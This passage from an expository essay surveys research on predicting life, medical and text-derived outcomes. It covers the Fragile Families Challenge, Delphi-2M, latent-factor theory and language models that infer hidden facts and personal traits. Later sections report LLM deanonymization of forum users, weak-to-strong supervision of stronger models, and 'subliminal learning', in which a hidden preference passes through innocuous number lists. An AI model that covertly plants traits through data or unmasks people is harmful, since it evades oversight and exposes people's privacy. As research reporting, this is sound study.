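The survey has followed thousands of American children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, teachers and children, and visited homes to test the children and observe their surroundings. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used the data to run a contest. Each team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half the families. The teams had to predict the outcomes for the other half: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the family was evicted, the main carer lost a job, or the main carer took part in job training.

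The organisers scored each entry by the share of variation it explained in held-out families. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the training average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the entries. It used four variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, at age nine.

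The score for grades corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, about the same as Kosinski and colleagues found between Facebook Likes and openness to experience, so it is not unusually low. The organisers were also disappointed that adding nearly 13,000 variables to the first four improved the predictions so little.

The scores for the yes-or-no outcomes look worse than they are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which rescored the contest with a different measure, notes that the original scores are hard to compare across outcomes with different rates. In the training data, 23% of carers took part in job training but only 6% of families were evicted. Suppose a model could identify a tenth of all families as having a 22% risk of eviction, compared with about 4% for the rest. This would be useful to a housing charity, but the model would explain only 5% of the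 variation, because most families keep their homes even in the high-risk group.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them barely helped. All the teams had trouble predicting the same families. Salganik and colleagues took this as evidence that the difficulty came more from the task than from the methods. But part of the pattern would arise whenever models have little useful information, because if they all predict grades close to the average, they will all be badly wrong about the children with very high or very low grades.

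### Luck, missing facts and too few families

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. To look into this, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. They divided the error into two parts:

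expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error, which corresponds to noise in the earlier formula, is the variation in outcomes among people who have identical values on every feature. Learning error, which corresponds to bias and variance together, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. A boy called Charles spent one term attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades that term averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and recovered when his mother moved him back upstairs. The survey also missed some earlier facts, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning, and recorded others too crudely. Hennessey described her relationship with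 her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

These stories illustrate sources of error but can't establish how much error each one produces, because families whose children did as well as predicted have presumably had deaths and helpful neighbours too. The contest data also left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and a family's risk of eviction or job loss may depend heavily on local housing and labour markets. Some of what looks like luck in this dataset could therefore be predictable with other data.

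Learning error is harder to detect in interview data. The teams had 2,121 training cases for grades and about six times as many features. By the earlier rule for ridge regression, which assumes independent features and equal numbers of features and cases, a score of 0.05 could mean that perfect weights would score about 0.22. Survey answers overlap a great deal, which makes learning easier than the rule implies, but the calculation is still a reason not to treat a low score as proof that an outcome is unpredictable. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* describes an entry that chose features partly with the lasso, which Shen and Xiu later found unreliable for weak signals. Since many other methods gave similar predictions, the lasso is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

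Lundberg and colleagues see a dilemma in adding features, which reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Even if every feature had only two possible values, 12,942 features would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² different life histories, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Narrowing the list to 1,000 features and considering only pairs of them would still leave 500,500 parameters to estimate.

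Using a different kind of feature may improve predictions more than adding more features. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The result held, with more variation, among the 1,618 people with complete data. This is consistent with the Challenge, because ability influences every sentence a person writes, whereas a layoff in a particular year may depend on an employer's finances.

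### Predictions from medical records

In 2024 Lee-St. John, Kanwar and colleagues at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi published a model that uses the hospital's ordinary records to predict a first stroke or heart attack within 12 months. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms that comprehensively leverage and continuously learn* presents the model as a proof of concept for a general method. They tested it by replaying 66 months of the hospital's history as though it had not happened yet. The test covered over half a million patients (published accounts give both 558,105 and 588,105) and 3.4 million patient-months.

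Nobody corrected the records by hand. An automatic procedure started with more than 32,000 variables, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and descriptions of visits, and kept between about 900 and 4,000 of them. It did not discard variables for being correlated. Lee-St. John and colleagues report that the model did significantly better than would be expected of the standard risk calculator. That calculator is a weak baseline, because the project began when calculators designed for Western populations proved unreliable in Abu Dhabi. A fairer baseline would be a small model fitted to the same local patients, like the four-variable regression in the Challenge.

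The team proposes that each hospital run the same procedure on its own data instead of importing the finished model, because a model meant for every hospital can use only the variables that all of them record. The appropriate outside test is therefore to repeat the whole procedure in other hospitals and compare each result with a simple local model.

The disease-history model Delphi-2M has had a more conventional outside test. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapted a small language model to read a person's medical history as a sequence of diagnoses and ages. The model also takes in sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, and estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death. It has 2.2 million parameters and was trained on data from 402,799 people in UK Biobank.

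| Test of Delphi-2M | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Other UK Biobank participants, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same, predicting ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK Biobank, a later year after a one-year gap | 0.69 |
| Danish national records | 0.67 |

These figures compare people of the same sex and similar age, so a model that used only age and sex would score about 0.5. The first figure is slightly inflated because the team also used those participants to choose the model's settings, and because a next diagnosis often follows closely from an acute illness already in the record. The Danish test is the strictest. The team applied the model to 1.93 million people without retraining it and without data on their weight, smoking or drinking. Its score was only 0.02 lower than for the later year in Britain.

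Delphi-2M was about as accurate as the usual clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and more accurate than those for death, but it was less accurate for diabetes than the HbA1c blood-sugar test alone. Many weak signals from a medical history can therefore predict a disease less accurately than one direct measurement of the process behind it.

Individual futures also remain mostly unpredictable. When Shmatko and colleagues used the model to simulate what would happen to people after age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses for the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for simulations based on age and sex. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct.

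Delphi-2M's results look better than those of the Fragile Families Challenge partly because the two used different measures. If scores follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.69 for a disease that affects 1% of people corresponds to explaining less than 1% of the variation. By the contest's measure, Delphi-2M would look worse than the entries that disappointed the organisers. The more important difference is that a detailed medical history clearly improved predictions based on age and sex, whereas a detailed family history hardly improved predictions based on four facts.

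Some of Delphi-2M's accuracy comes from how UK Biobank assembled its data. The biobank had hospital records for some participants and only general practitioners' notes or self-reports for others. For people who already had hospital records, the model predicted diseases that appear only in such records at about ten times the rate it did for other people. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part reflects which records were available. The model lost only a little accuracy on Danish data, where nearly all the diagnoses came from a single national hospital register and differences between sources would have helped much less. This suggests that most of what it learned was about disease.

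The hidden cause is easier to identify in a model that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to HospiMedica's *AI Model Predicts 10-Year Stroke Risk from Standard ECG*, signs of trouble in the heart's upper chambers were among the strongest influences on the model's predictions, and the model was particularly accurate for strokes caused by clots from the heart. One hidden condition could explain both results by altering the recording today and causing a clot years later. The neurologist Rahul Mahajan cautioned that the tool's usefulness depends on confirmation in prospective studies.

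### Estimating a hidden cause from faulty signs

A small calculation shows that many unreliable features can together reveal one hidden factor. Let z be that factor, such as a patient's general frailty, and suppose it is normally distributed with mean zero. Each of p features equals z plus its own independent, normally distributed noise. The noise has the same variance as z, so it accounts for half the variation in each feature. The task is to guess whether z is positive.

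The best guess is the sign of the features' average. The average equals z plus leftover noise, whose standard deviation is 1/√p times that of z. The guess is wrong only if the leftover noise points the opposite way from z and is larger. To find how often this happens, plot z on one axis and the leftover noise, rescaled to the same spread, on the other. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely, and the wrong guesses fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/√p). Dividing their combined angle by the full circle gives

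probability of error = arctan(1/√p) / π

The middle column of the table gives the results. The right-hand column shows what they would be if half of the noise variance in each feature came from measurement errors and those errors were all corrected.

| Features | Error with faulty measurements | Error with perfect measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.7% |

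Measuring ten features perfectly reduces the error from 10% to 7%, and so does adding ten more faulty features. Once the ten features are measured perfectly, cleaning can't reduce the error any further, but using a hundred faulty features reduces it to 3%.

Any two of these features have a correlation of 0.5 because they all depend on z, the quantity the model estimates. The noise around z is independent. If the correlation came from shared noise instead, the earlier accumulation formula would show little gain from combining many features. The correlation is also useful because a model can learn it from patients whose outcomes are unknown.

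A model can estimate z well and still predict an outcome poorly. Suppose that 60% of patients with a positive z return to hospital and 40% of those with a negative z do. Predictions from one feature would be right 55% of the time, from ten features 58%, and from a hundred 59%. Accuracy could not exceed 60%, however many features were used. The Fragile Families results would look much like this if the four baseline variables already gave a fair estimate of a family's circumstances, and if the outcome depended mostly on other things.

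### Many faulty features against a few clean ones

*From Garbage to Gold*, published in March 2026, develops this idea into a general theory. Lee-St. John and colleagues say they began it to explain the Abu Dhabi result after the fact, and two of the three authors had worked on that study. In their model, a few hidden yes-or-no states drive both the outcome and many more true features. The records contain faulty versions of those features.

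The theory separates two kinds of noise that most accounts combine. Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true one, such as a mistyped blood test. Structural uncertainty is what would remain unknown about the hidden states even if every recorded value were correct. A perfectly measured heart function, for instance, is still an imperfect guide to the underlying disease, because patients with the same disease differ. Cleaning a fixed set of features removes only measurement error. Adding different features reduces both, and Lee-St. John and colleagues prove that with unlimited features the hidden states become fully known. With m features, the chance of misidentifying them is at most

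exp(−mR)

where R measures how well the average feature separates the two combinations of hidden states that are hardest to tell apart. This falls much faster than the error in the worked example, where it takes four times as many features to halve the error. The difference arises because z can lie arbitrarily close to zero, while a yes-or-no state has no borderline cases.

A new feature can therefore help by responding to a hidden state that the others miss, or by providing another independent reading of a state they already cover. A copy of an existing column does neither, but removing correlated features to avoid duplication may also remove the independent readings that correct one another's errors.

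The theory also offers an answer to the dilemma that Lundberg and colleagues described. A dataset with 12,942 yes-or-no features has an astronomical number of possible patterns, but if four hidden states produce them, a model has only 16 combinations to learn about. The training data then need to contain enough people with each combination. Adding features makes the combinations easier to recognise without making any of them rarer. Kosinski and colleagues relied on something similar when they compressed their table of Likes.

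Capacity also matters in this account. With several hidden states, the best prediction is an average of the outcome rates for each combination of states, weighted by how probable that combination is for the patient. The effect of any one feature depends on the rest, because one more sign changes little once the others have made the patient's combination clear. A plain weighted sum cannot represent this exactly, so Lee-St. John and colleagues argue that flexible models have an advantage. Their proof covers only yes-or-no variables. In the worked example, where everything is normally distributed, a plain average is already the best estimate of z.

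### Shared errors and wrong labels

Here too, correlated noise limits how much a model can gain by combining more features. If one badly calibrated machine had produced all the features in the worked example, so that they shared a tenth of their noise variance, the error would never fall below about 10%.

Lee-St. John and colleagues analyse a subtler case, in which some patients' records pass through a less reliable process and the data do not show which patients these are. If the process affects only a limited number of features, the others compensate. If it affects a fixed fraction of them, some uncertainty about the hidden states can remain however many features are added. The theoretical limit is worst when half the patients are affected. A fault in 99% of records can do less harm, because the model can treat every record as faulty. Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore suggest that 100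 sensors from ten manufacturers may be safer than 100 from one, even if the individual sensors are worse.

A flexible enough model might learn to treat a shared fault as one more hidden state and separate it from the real ones. The paper shows that this is mathematically possible but not when it works in practice. Each extra state also requires more training data.

Errors that affect both the features and the outcome are the most dangerous. Suppose a hospital's coding habits influence both the diagnoses in a patient's history and the code that records a stroke. The model will learn those habits because they predict the recorded outcome, and more features will help it learn them better. As with other shortcuts, testing on held-out patients from the same hospital will not expose the problem. Lee-St. John and colleagues call this "malignant overfitting". They contrast it with the benign overfitting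 of random label errors, which they think the same hidden structure makes less harmful.

The Abu Dhabi study could be vulnerable to this, since its features and outcomes come from the same hospital's records. A patient who usually goes elsewhere will have a short history there, and a stroke treated at another hospital may never appear in it. A model that predicts no stroke from a short history would then be wrongly marked correct. The paper's advice is to focus on checking the outcomes, which means cleaning one column instead of thousands.

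### What the simulations test

Lee-St. John and colleagues tested the theory on artificial patients. In each of 20 runs, four hidden states generated an outcome and 4,000 candidate features, half of which were pure noise. Every candidate was wrong about 10% of the time. The conventional approach used roughly two error-free features for each effective combination of the hidden states, or at most 32 features in total. The alternatives could use up to 1,500 faulty ones. Given enough faulty features, a random forest trained on 12,000 cases predicted better than it did with the few clean ones, even when the researchers picked the faulty features at random.

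This result was almost inevitable. For weak yes-or-no signals, a 10% error rate leaves each feature with about 64% of its information, so 50 faulty features contain about as much as 32 clean ones of the same strength. Even a random selection of 1,500 features, half of them useless, has 750 informative ones. The clean set did worse mainly because it was small. A harder test would have compared cleaning 300 features with collecting 600 on the same budget.

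Among the methods for choosing features, those that used the outcome learned fastest at first. After about an eighth of the budget, one that penalised overlap between features fell slightly behind one that did not, apparently because it had begun to select pure noise over overlapping features that were still useful. A third method did not use the outcome and selected features only for what they revealed about the hidden states, yet it nearly caught up by the end.

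All of these simulations assume, as the theory requires, that the hidden states exist and drive the outcome, and that the errors are independent and do not affect the labels. They therefore check that the mechanism works when those conditions hold, including with a limited number of examples. They don't show how often hospital records or surveys meet those conditions, and they leave out shared errors, the main weakness identified in the theory.

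### Foreseeing which datasets will surprise

A theory of surprising predictions would be most useful if it could identify promising datasets before anyone trains a model. Lee-St. John and colleagues suggest some checks. Features should form clusters, with stronger correlations within clusters than between them. A few directions should account for much of the variation, with many others each accounting for a similarly small amount. The clusters should also make sense to specialists, who would recognize high blood pressure and insulin resistance, for example, as signs of one metabolic disorder.

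These checks are weak, because shared measurement errors also produce clusters and faulty data distort the standard statistical tests for hidden factors. In Delphi-2M's internal representation, for example, diseases of the same type lie close together, although the model was not given doctors' classification of them. Common causes would produce this pattern, but some of the groupings reflect whether a diagnosis came from a hospital, a family doctor or the patient.

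The Fragile Families data would probably have passed. Social scientists wrote many of the questions to measure underlying conditions such as hardship or the quality of a relationship, so the answers should form clusters that make sense to experts. But the clusters depend only on the features, so they can't show whether the underlying conditions determine who gets evicted six years later. The theory assumes that they do. Lundberg and colleagues expect such a link to be unusual in life histories, and name only two likely exceptions to their pessimism about prediction: outcomes that depend on something simple, such as their own earlier values, and predictions over very short periods.

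The account does allow some narrower forecasts, such as when extra features will stop helping. A researcher can split the features into two random halves, estimate the hidden factor from each, and see how closely the estimates agree. In the worked example, their correlation would be 0.67 with four features and 0.98 with a hundred. At 0.98, more features of the same kind would add almost nothing, whatever outcome is being predicted. The check needs no outcome data, but a shared measurement error would also make the estimates agree.

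Another forecast concerns which cases a model will predict well. Anyone who had suspected that an electrocardiogram reveals disease of the heart's upper chambers could have predicted that the model would do best on strokes from clots in the heart. That forecast would have come from knowledge of the heart, not from the theory. *From Garbage to Gold* offers only one check that involves the outcome, which is to train a flexible model and a simple one and see whether the flexible one predicts much better. Developers can complete this check only after training the models, which is too late to forecast a surprising result.

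## From 2020: language models that combine scattered hints

The models described so far each predicted a fixed outcome, such as a patient's sex or next month's return. Developers first train a language model only to predict the next word of a text, but the finished model can also translate, do arithmetic and guess a stranger's age. Some of these results come from combining hints scattered over thousands of passages. In other cases, the model already had the ability before the training that seemed to produce it.

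### Many tasks in one

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that follows, and training reduces the average loss. Predicting different words takes different knowledge. The researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Intuitions on language models*. "The capital of Azerbaijan is" calls for geography, "3 + 8 + 4 =" calls for arithmetic, and the last word of a film review may depend on whether the writer enjoyed the film. Wei estimates that there are millions of such tasks.

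Even a rare skill can be worth learning. Suppose that one word in a million depends on arithmetic, and that learning arithmetic raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only about 0.000002, too little to notice. But a trillion words of text contain a million such cases, and each one changes the weights in a similar direction, so their effects accumulate. A small model may still not learn the skill, because it can reduce its loss more by using its parameters for more common patterns. Somebody who read the training text could therefore list many skills that would help, but couldn't tell which of them a given model would learn.

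### The sentiment unit

An early sign of this came from OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly one character. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, or units. The researchers used these units to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A single unit classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly by itself, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed this unit at a positive value, and mostly unfavourable ones when they fixed it at a negative value.

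A reviewer's opinion is a latent factor that influences words throughout the review, so a running estimate of it helps predict the next character. The network had combined many weak clues to that opinion into one strong feature. This also explains why a lasso-type penalty, which does badly on weak signals, worked well here with few labelled reviews.

Radford and colleagues had chosen reviews hoping the network would learn sentiment, so the surprise was how neatly it did. The choice of text also limited the network. It did poorly at comparing descriptions of pictures. On reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, perhaps because product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere.

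### GPT-3

Until 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it, training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to skip this step. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. For each task, they put an instruction in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, and left the weights unchanged.

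| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), accuracy | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), score out of 100 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

On trivia, GPT-3 matched or beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, OpenAI's previous model had scored 55 a year earlier. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another.

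Brown and colleagues had partly expected the direction of these results. Loss had been falling smoothly as models grew, and they thought that learning from examples in the prompt might improve in the same way. It did, and larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones. Expectations changed because one model could do so many tasks without further training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or only recognised one from its training data. Later researchers could separate these possibilities better because they controlled the training data.

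### A city identified by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could recover a fact removed from its training data if indirect hints remained. They replaced the names of five well-known cities with labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave either the direction or a noisy distance between a hidden city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, without identifying the hidden city.

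When asked for the cities' real names, ten models fine-tuned in this way were right 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% in multiple-choice questions where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning examples never mentioned food.

A person with a globe could have solved this puzzle from the training data. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually decides between them. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned models combined the distances without writing out any reasoning. Ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, also without written reasoning, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training.

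In another task, each training example really was weak evidence, a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the team could work out which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This worked for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

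These results are consistent with the models inferring a latent factor, such as a location that explains thousands of distances. Existing knowledge also helped, because GPT-3.5 could already answer questions about French food and fine-tuning only had to connect a new name with Paris.

The method became less reliable when the hidden fact was more complicated. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down simple functions such as x + 14, but they had trouble with longer formulas. When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Both are far weaker than the models of 2026, so these failures are poor evidence about what current models can infer.

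The hidden fact can also concern the model itself. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can describe a behaviour that they have only practised in training. But the same process can produce falsehoods. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that five language models learned to link facts that occur together in training, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose several new people in the training data live in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and happen to play chess. A model may reasonably infer that another Lisbon resident speaks Portuguese, but it may also infer, without good reason, that this person plays chess.

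### Personal traits in ordinary writing

A model can also combine hints that it first receives in the prompt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex and 92.7% for place of birth, but only 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

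People could detect these traits, unlike sex in retinal photographs. The researchers made the labels themselves by reading the comments, and they tested the models only on traits they were at least "quite certain" of. The study therefore could not have revealed a trait that only a machine can infer. The researchers could also look things up online and see which forums the comments came from, while the models could not. The study did show that GPT-4 could do the work about 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than people.

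Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and numbers. This reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location from 86% to 55%. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the five traits the tool was supposed to protect, grouped by how hard the researchers had found each one to infer.

| Difficulty for people | Original comments | After removal |
|---|---|---|
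| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best on traits that users had stated outright, and less well on those they had only hinted at (levels 2 and 3). Level 4 is an exception because those cases often depended on details the researchers had to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool deletes such names. The percentages in the last row are weak evidence because they represent nine and eight correct answers out of 13.

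*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) extended this to advertising, inferring traits from the ads that people in Australia had been shown online. Language models matched or beat human judges, and they did much better with a person's whole history than with one browsing session. Income was hard for both the models and the judges to infer. Some of the signal may come from the advertisers, who often choose their audience by age or sex.

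Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, moved from inferring people's traits to identifying them by name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them and gave the wrong name for 25. It cost $1 to $4 per user. These users were easier to identify than most, since they had never tried to hide who they were.

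Such ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone because few people share all of them. Five independent facts, each true of one person in 50, together fit about one person in 312 million, which is close to the population of the United States. Finding that person still requires comparing many candidates. In a second experiment, the team matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles and allowed only 1% of the proposed matches to be wrong. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the true matches. A search for profiles with similar content found 4.4%, and adding a language model that reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%.

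Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab's team that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. Anyone with enough time to read the posts could therefore have foreseen these results. The explanation that fits best is that a prompt leads the model to apply knowledge it already has, such as where people make hook turns, to many clues at once.

The inferences fail when a person doesn't fit the usual pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes how six leading models misjudged an author's age when the writing style went against the stereotype. Formal writing often comes from older people, so a model that relies on this association can be accurate on average but confidently wrong about a teenager who writes formally.

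### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what a strong model learns from poor teaching, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used its predictions, mistakes included, to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and took its accuracy as the ceiling. Their measure of success was

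share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
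| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Averaging could explain some of this. If the teacher's mistakes were random, the student could learn the right pattern from the majority of labels, much as Condorcet's jury reaches the right verdict. But a small model's mistakes are partly systematic, and a large student has enough capacity to copy them. In the language tasks, however, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

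Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model could already do much of the task, and that the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Two of their results support this. On several language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the faulty labels also made the right answers easier to extract from the large models' internal activity. A simple classifier fitted to that activity, using correct labels, averaged 72% accuracy before any fine-tuning, 78% after fine-tuning on the faulty labels and 82% after fine-tuning on correct ones.

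Someone who read only the faulty labels would probably have expected a faulty student model. The student's earlier training data was a better guide, because Burns and colleagues think it very likely contained science questions much like those in one of their tests. Prior exposure to the task is not essential, however, since they found the same effect when an old image classifier labelled pictures for newer networks that had been trained without any labels.

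Too much training on the weak labels undoes the benefit, because the student begins to copy the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. A more practical method rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or reduced performance, when the two models were close in size.

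Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain how training on weak labels can bring out what a model has already learned. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a small network whose inputs have d dimensions. Earlier training has narrowed the task down to s of these dimensions, but the network still has to find the one direction among them that determines the answer. They prove that it can do so from the weak teacher's outputs with about s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, whereas a model without the earlier training would need at least about 10,000. The network also keeps what it had learned about other tasks, provided that enough of it is used only for those tasks.

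The proof assumes the useful earlier knowledge, so it cannot explain where that knowledge comes from. It also assumes normally distributed inputs that lie almost entirely within the relevant dimensions. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Earlier work had shown that weak-to-strong learning can fail from random starting weights. The paper proves that it succeeds if earlier training has brought the model close enough to a good solution. The student then improves until the teacher's bias stops further progress. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's stated confidence must match how often it is right. Existing knowledge can therefore correct some of the teacher's errors, but consistent errors still limit the student.

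### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the copy about its favourite animal. In one version with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

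Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Let δ be a small change in the weights that gives the teacher its preference, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer changes its weights by a multiple of JᵀJδ, and the overlap between this step and δ is

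δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data, including numbers, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. If the models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the guarantee no longer holds.

In these experiments the teacher usually gets its preference from an instruction, which leaves its weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Removing this pattern from the teacher stopped its numbers from passing on the preference, and adding it to a model with no instruction made that model's numbers pass the preference on. The student developed a closely matching pattern during fine-tuning, and cancelling that pattern removed more than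 half of the effect.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The preference transferred only when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each conversation. The 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% when the team left those instructions out of the final test. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or rewording the data also destroys the signal.

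Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute some of these conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They passed on a preference in a small model while training all the weights. They also tested directly whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. The table compares students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The first four rows use versions of one small model, Pythia.

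| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
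| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is rarer and usually much weaker. The last column also makes the weak cases look stronger than they are, because it leaves out the students that did not beat every control. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability.

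Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of Pythia saved at different stages of its original training. Early copies passed on little of the preference even when teacher and student started with identical weights, and the effect rose sharply in later copies. Similar starting parameters are still the best explanation for why the preference passes so much more easily between copies of one model, but both copies must also have learned something that links the numbers with the animal.

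A person reading the lists would find no reference to wolves, but a statistical comparison could still have revealed something unusual, at least in small models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in a larger model, where their order mattered more. Unusual frequencies don't reveal which animal the teacher prefers.

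Tests on the model itself are more informative. Before training any student, Blank and colleagues measured, for each of 16 animals, how often the internal pattern alone made a model name that animal. In their main model, this rate predicted fairly well which preferences a student would pick up. The pattern had no effect for four animals, and students picked up none of those preferences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), another team has recovered the hidden preference from the training data by searching for the instruction that best explains the data.

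## From 2022: sudden abilities and attempts to forecast them

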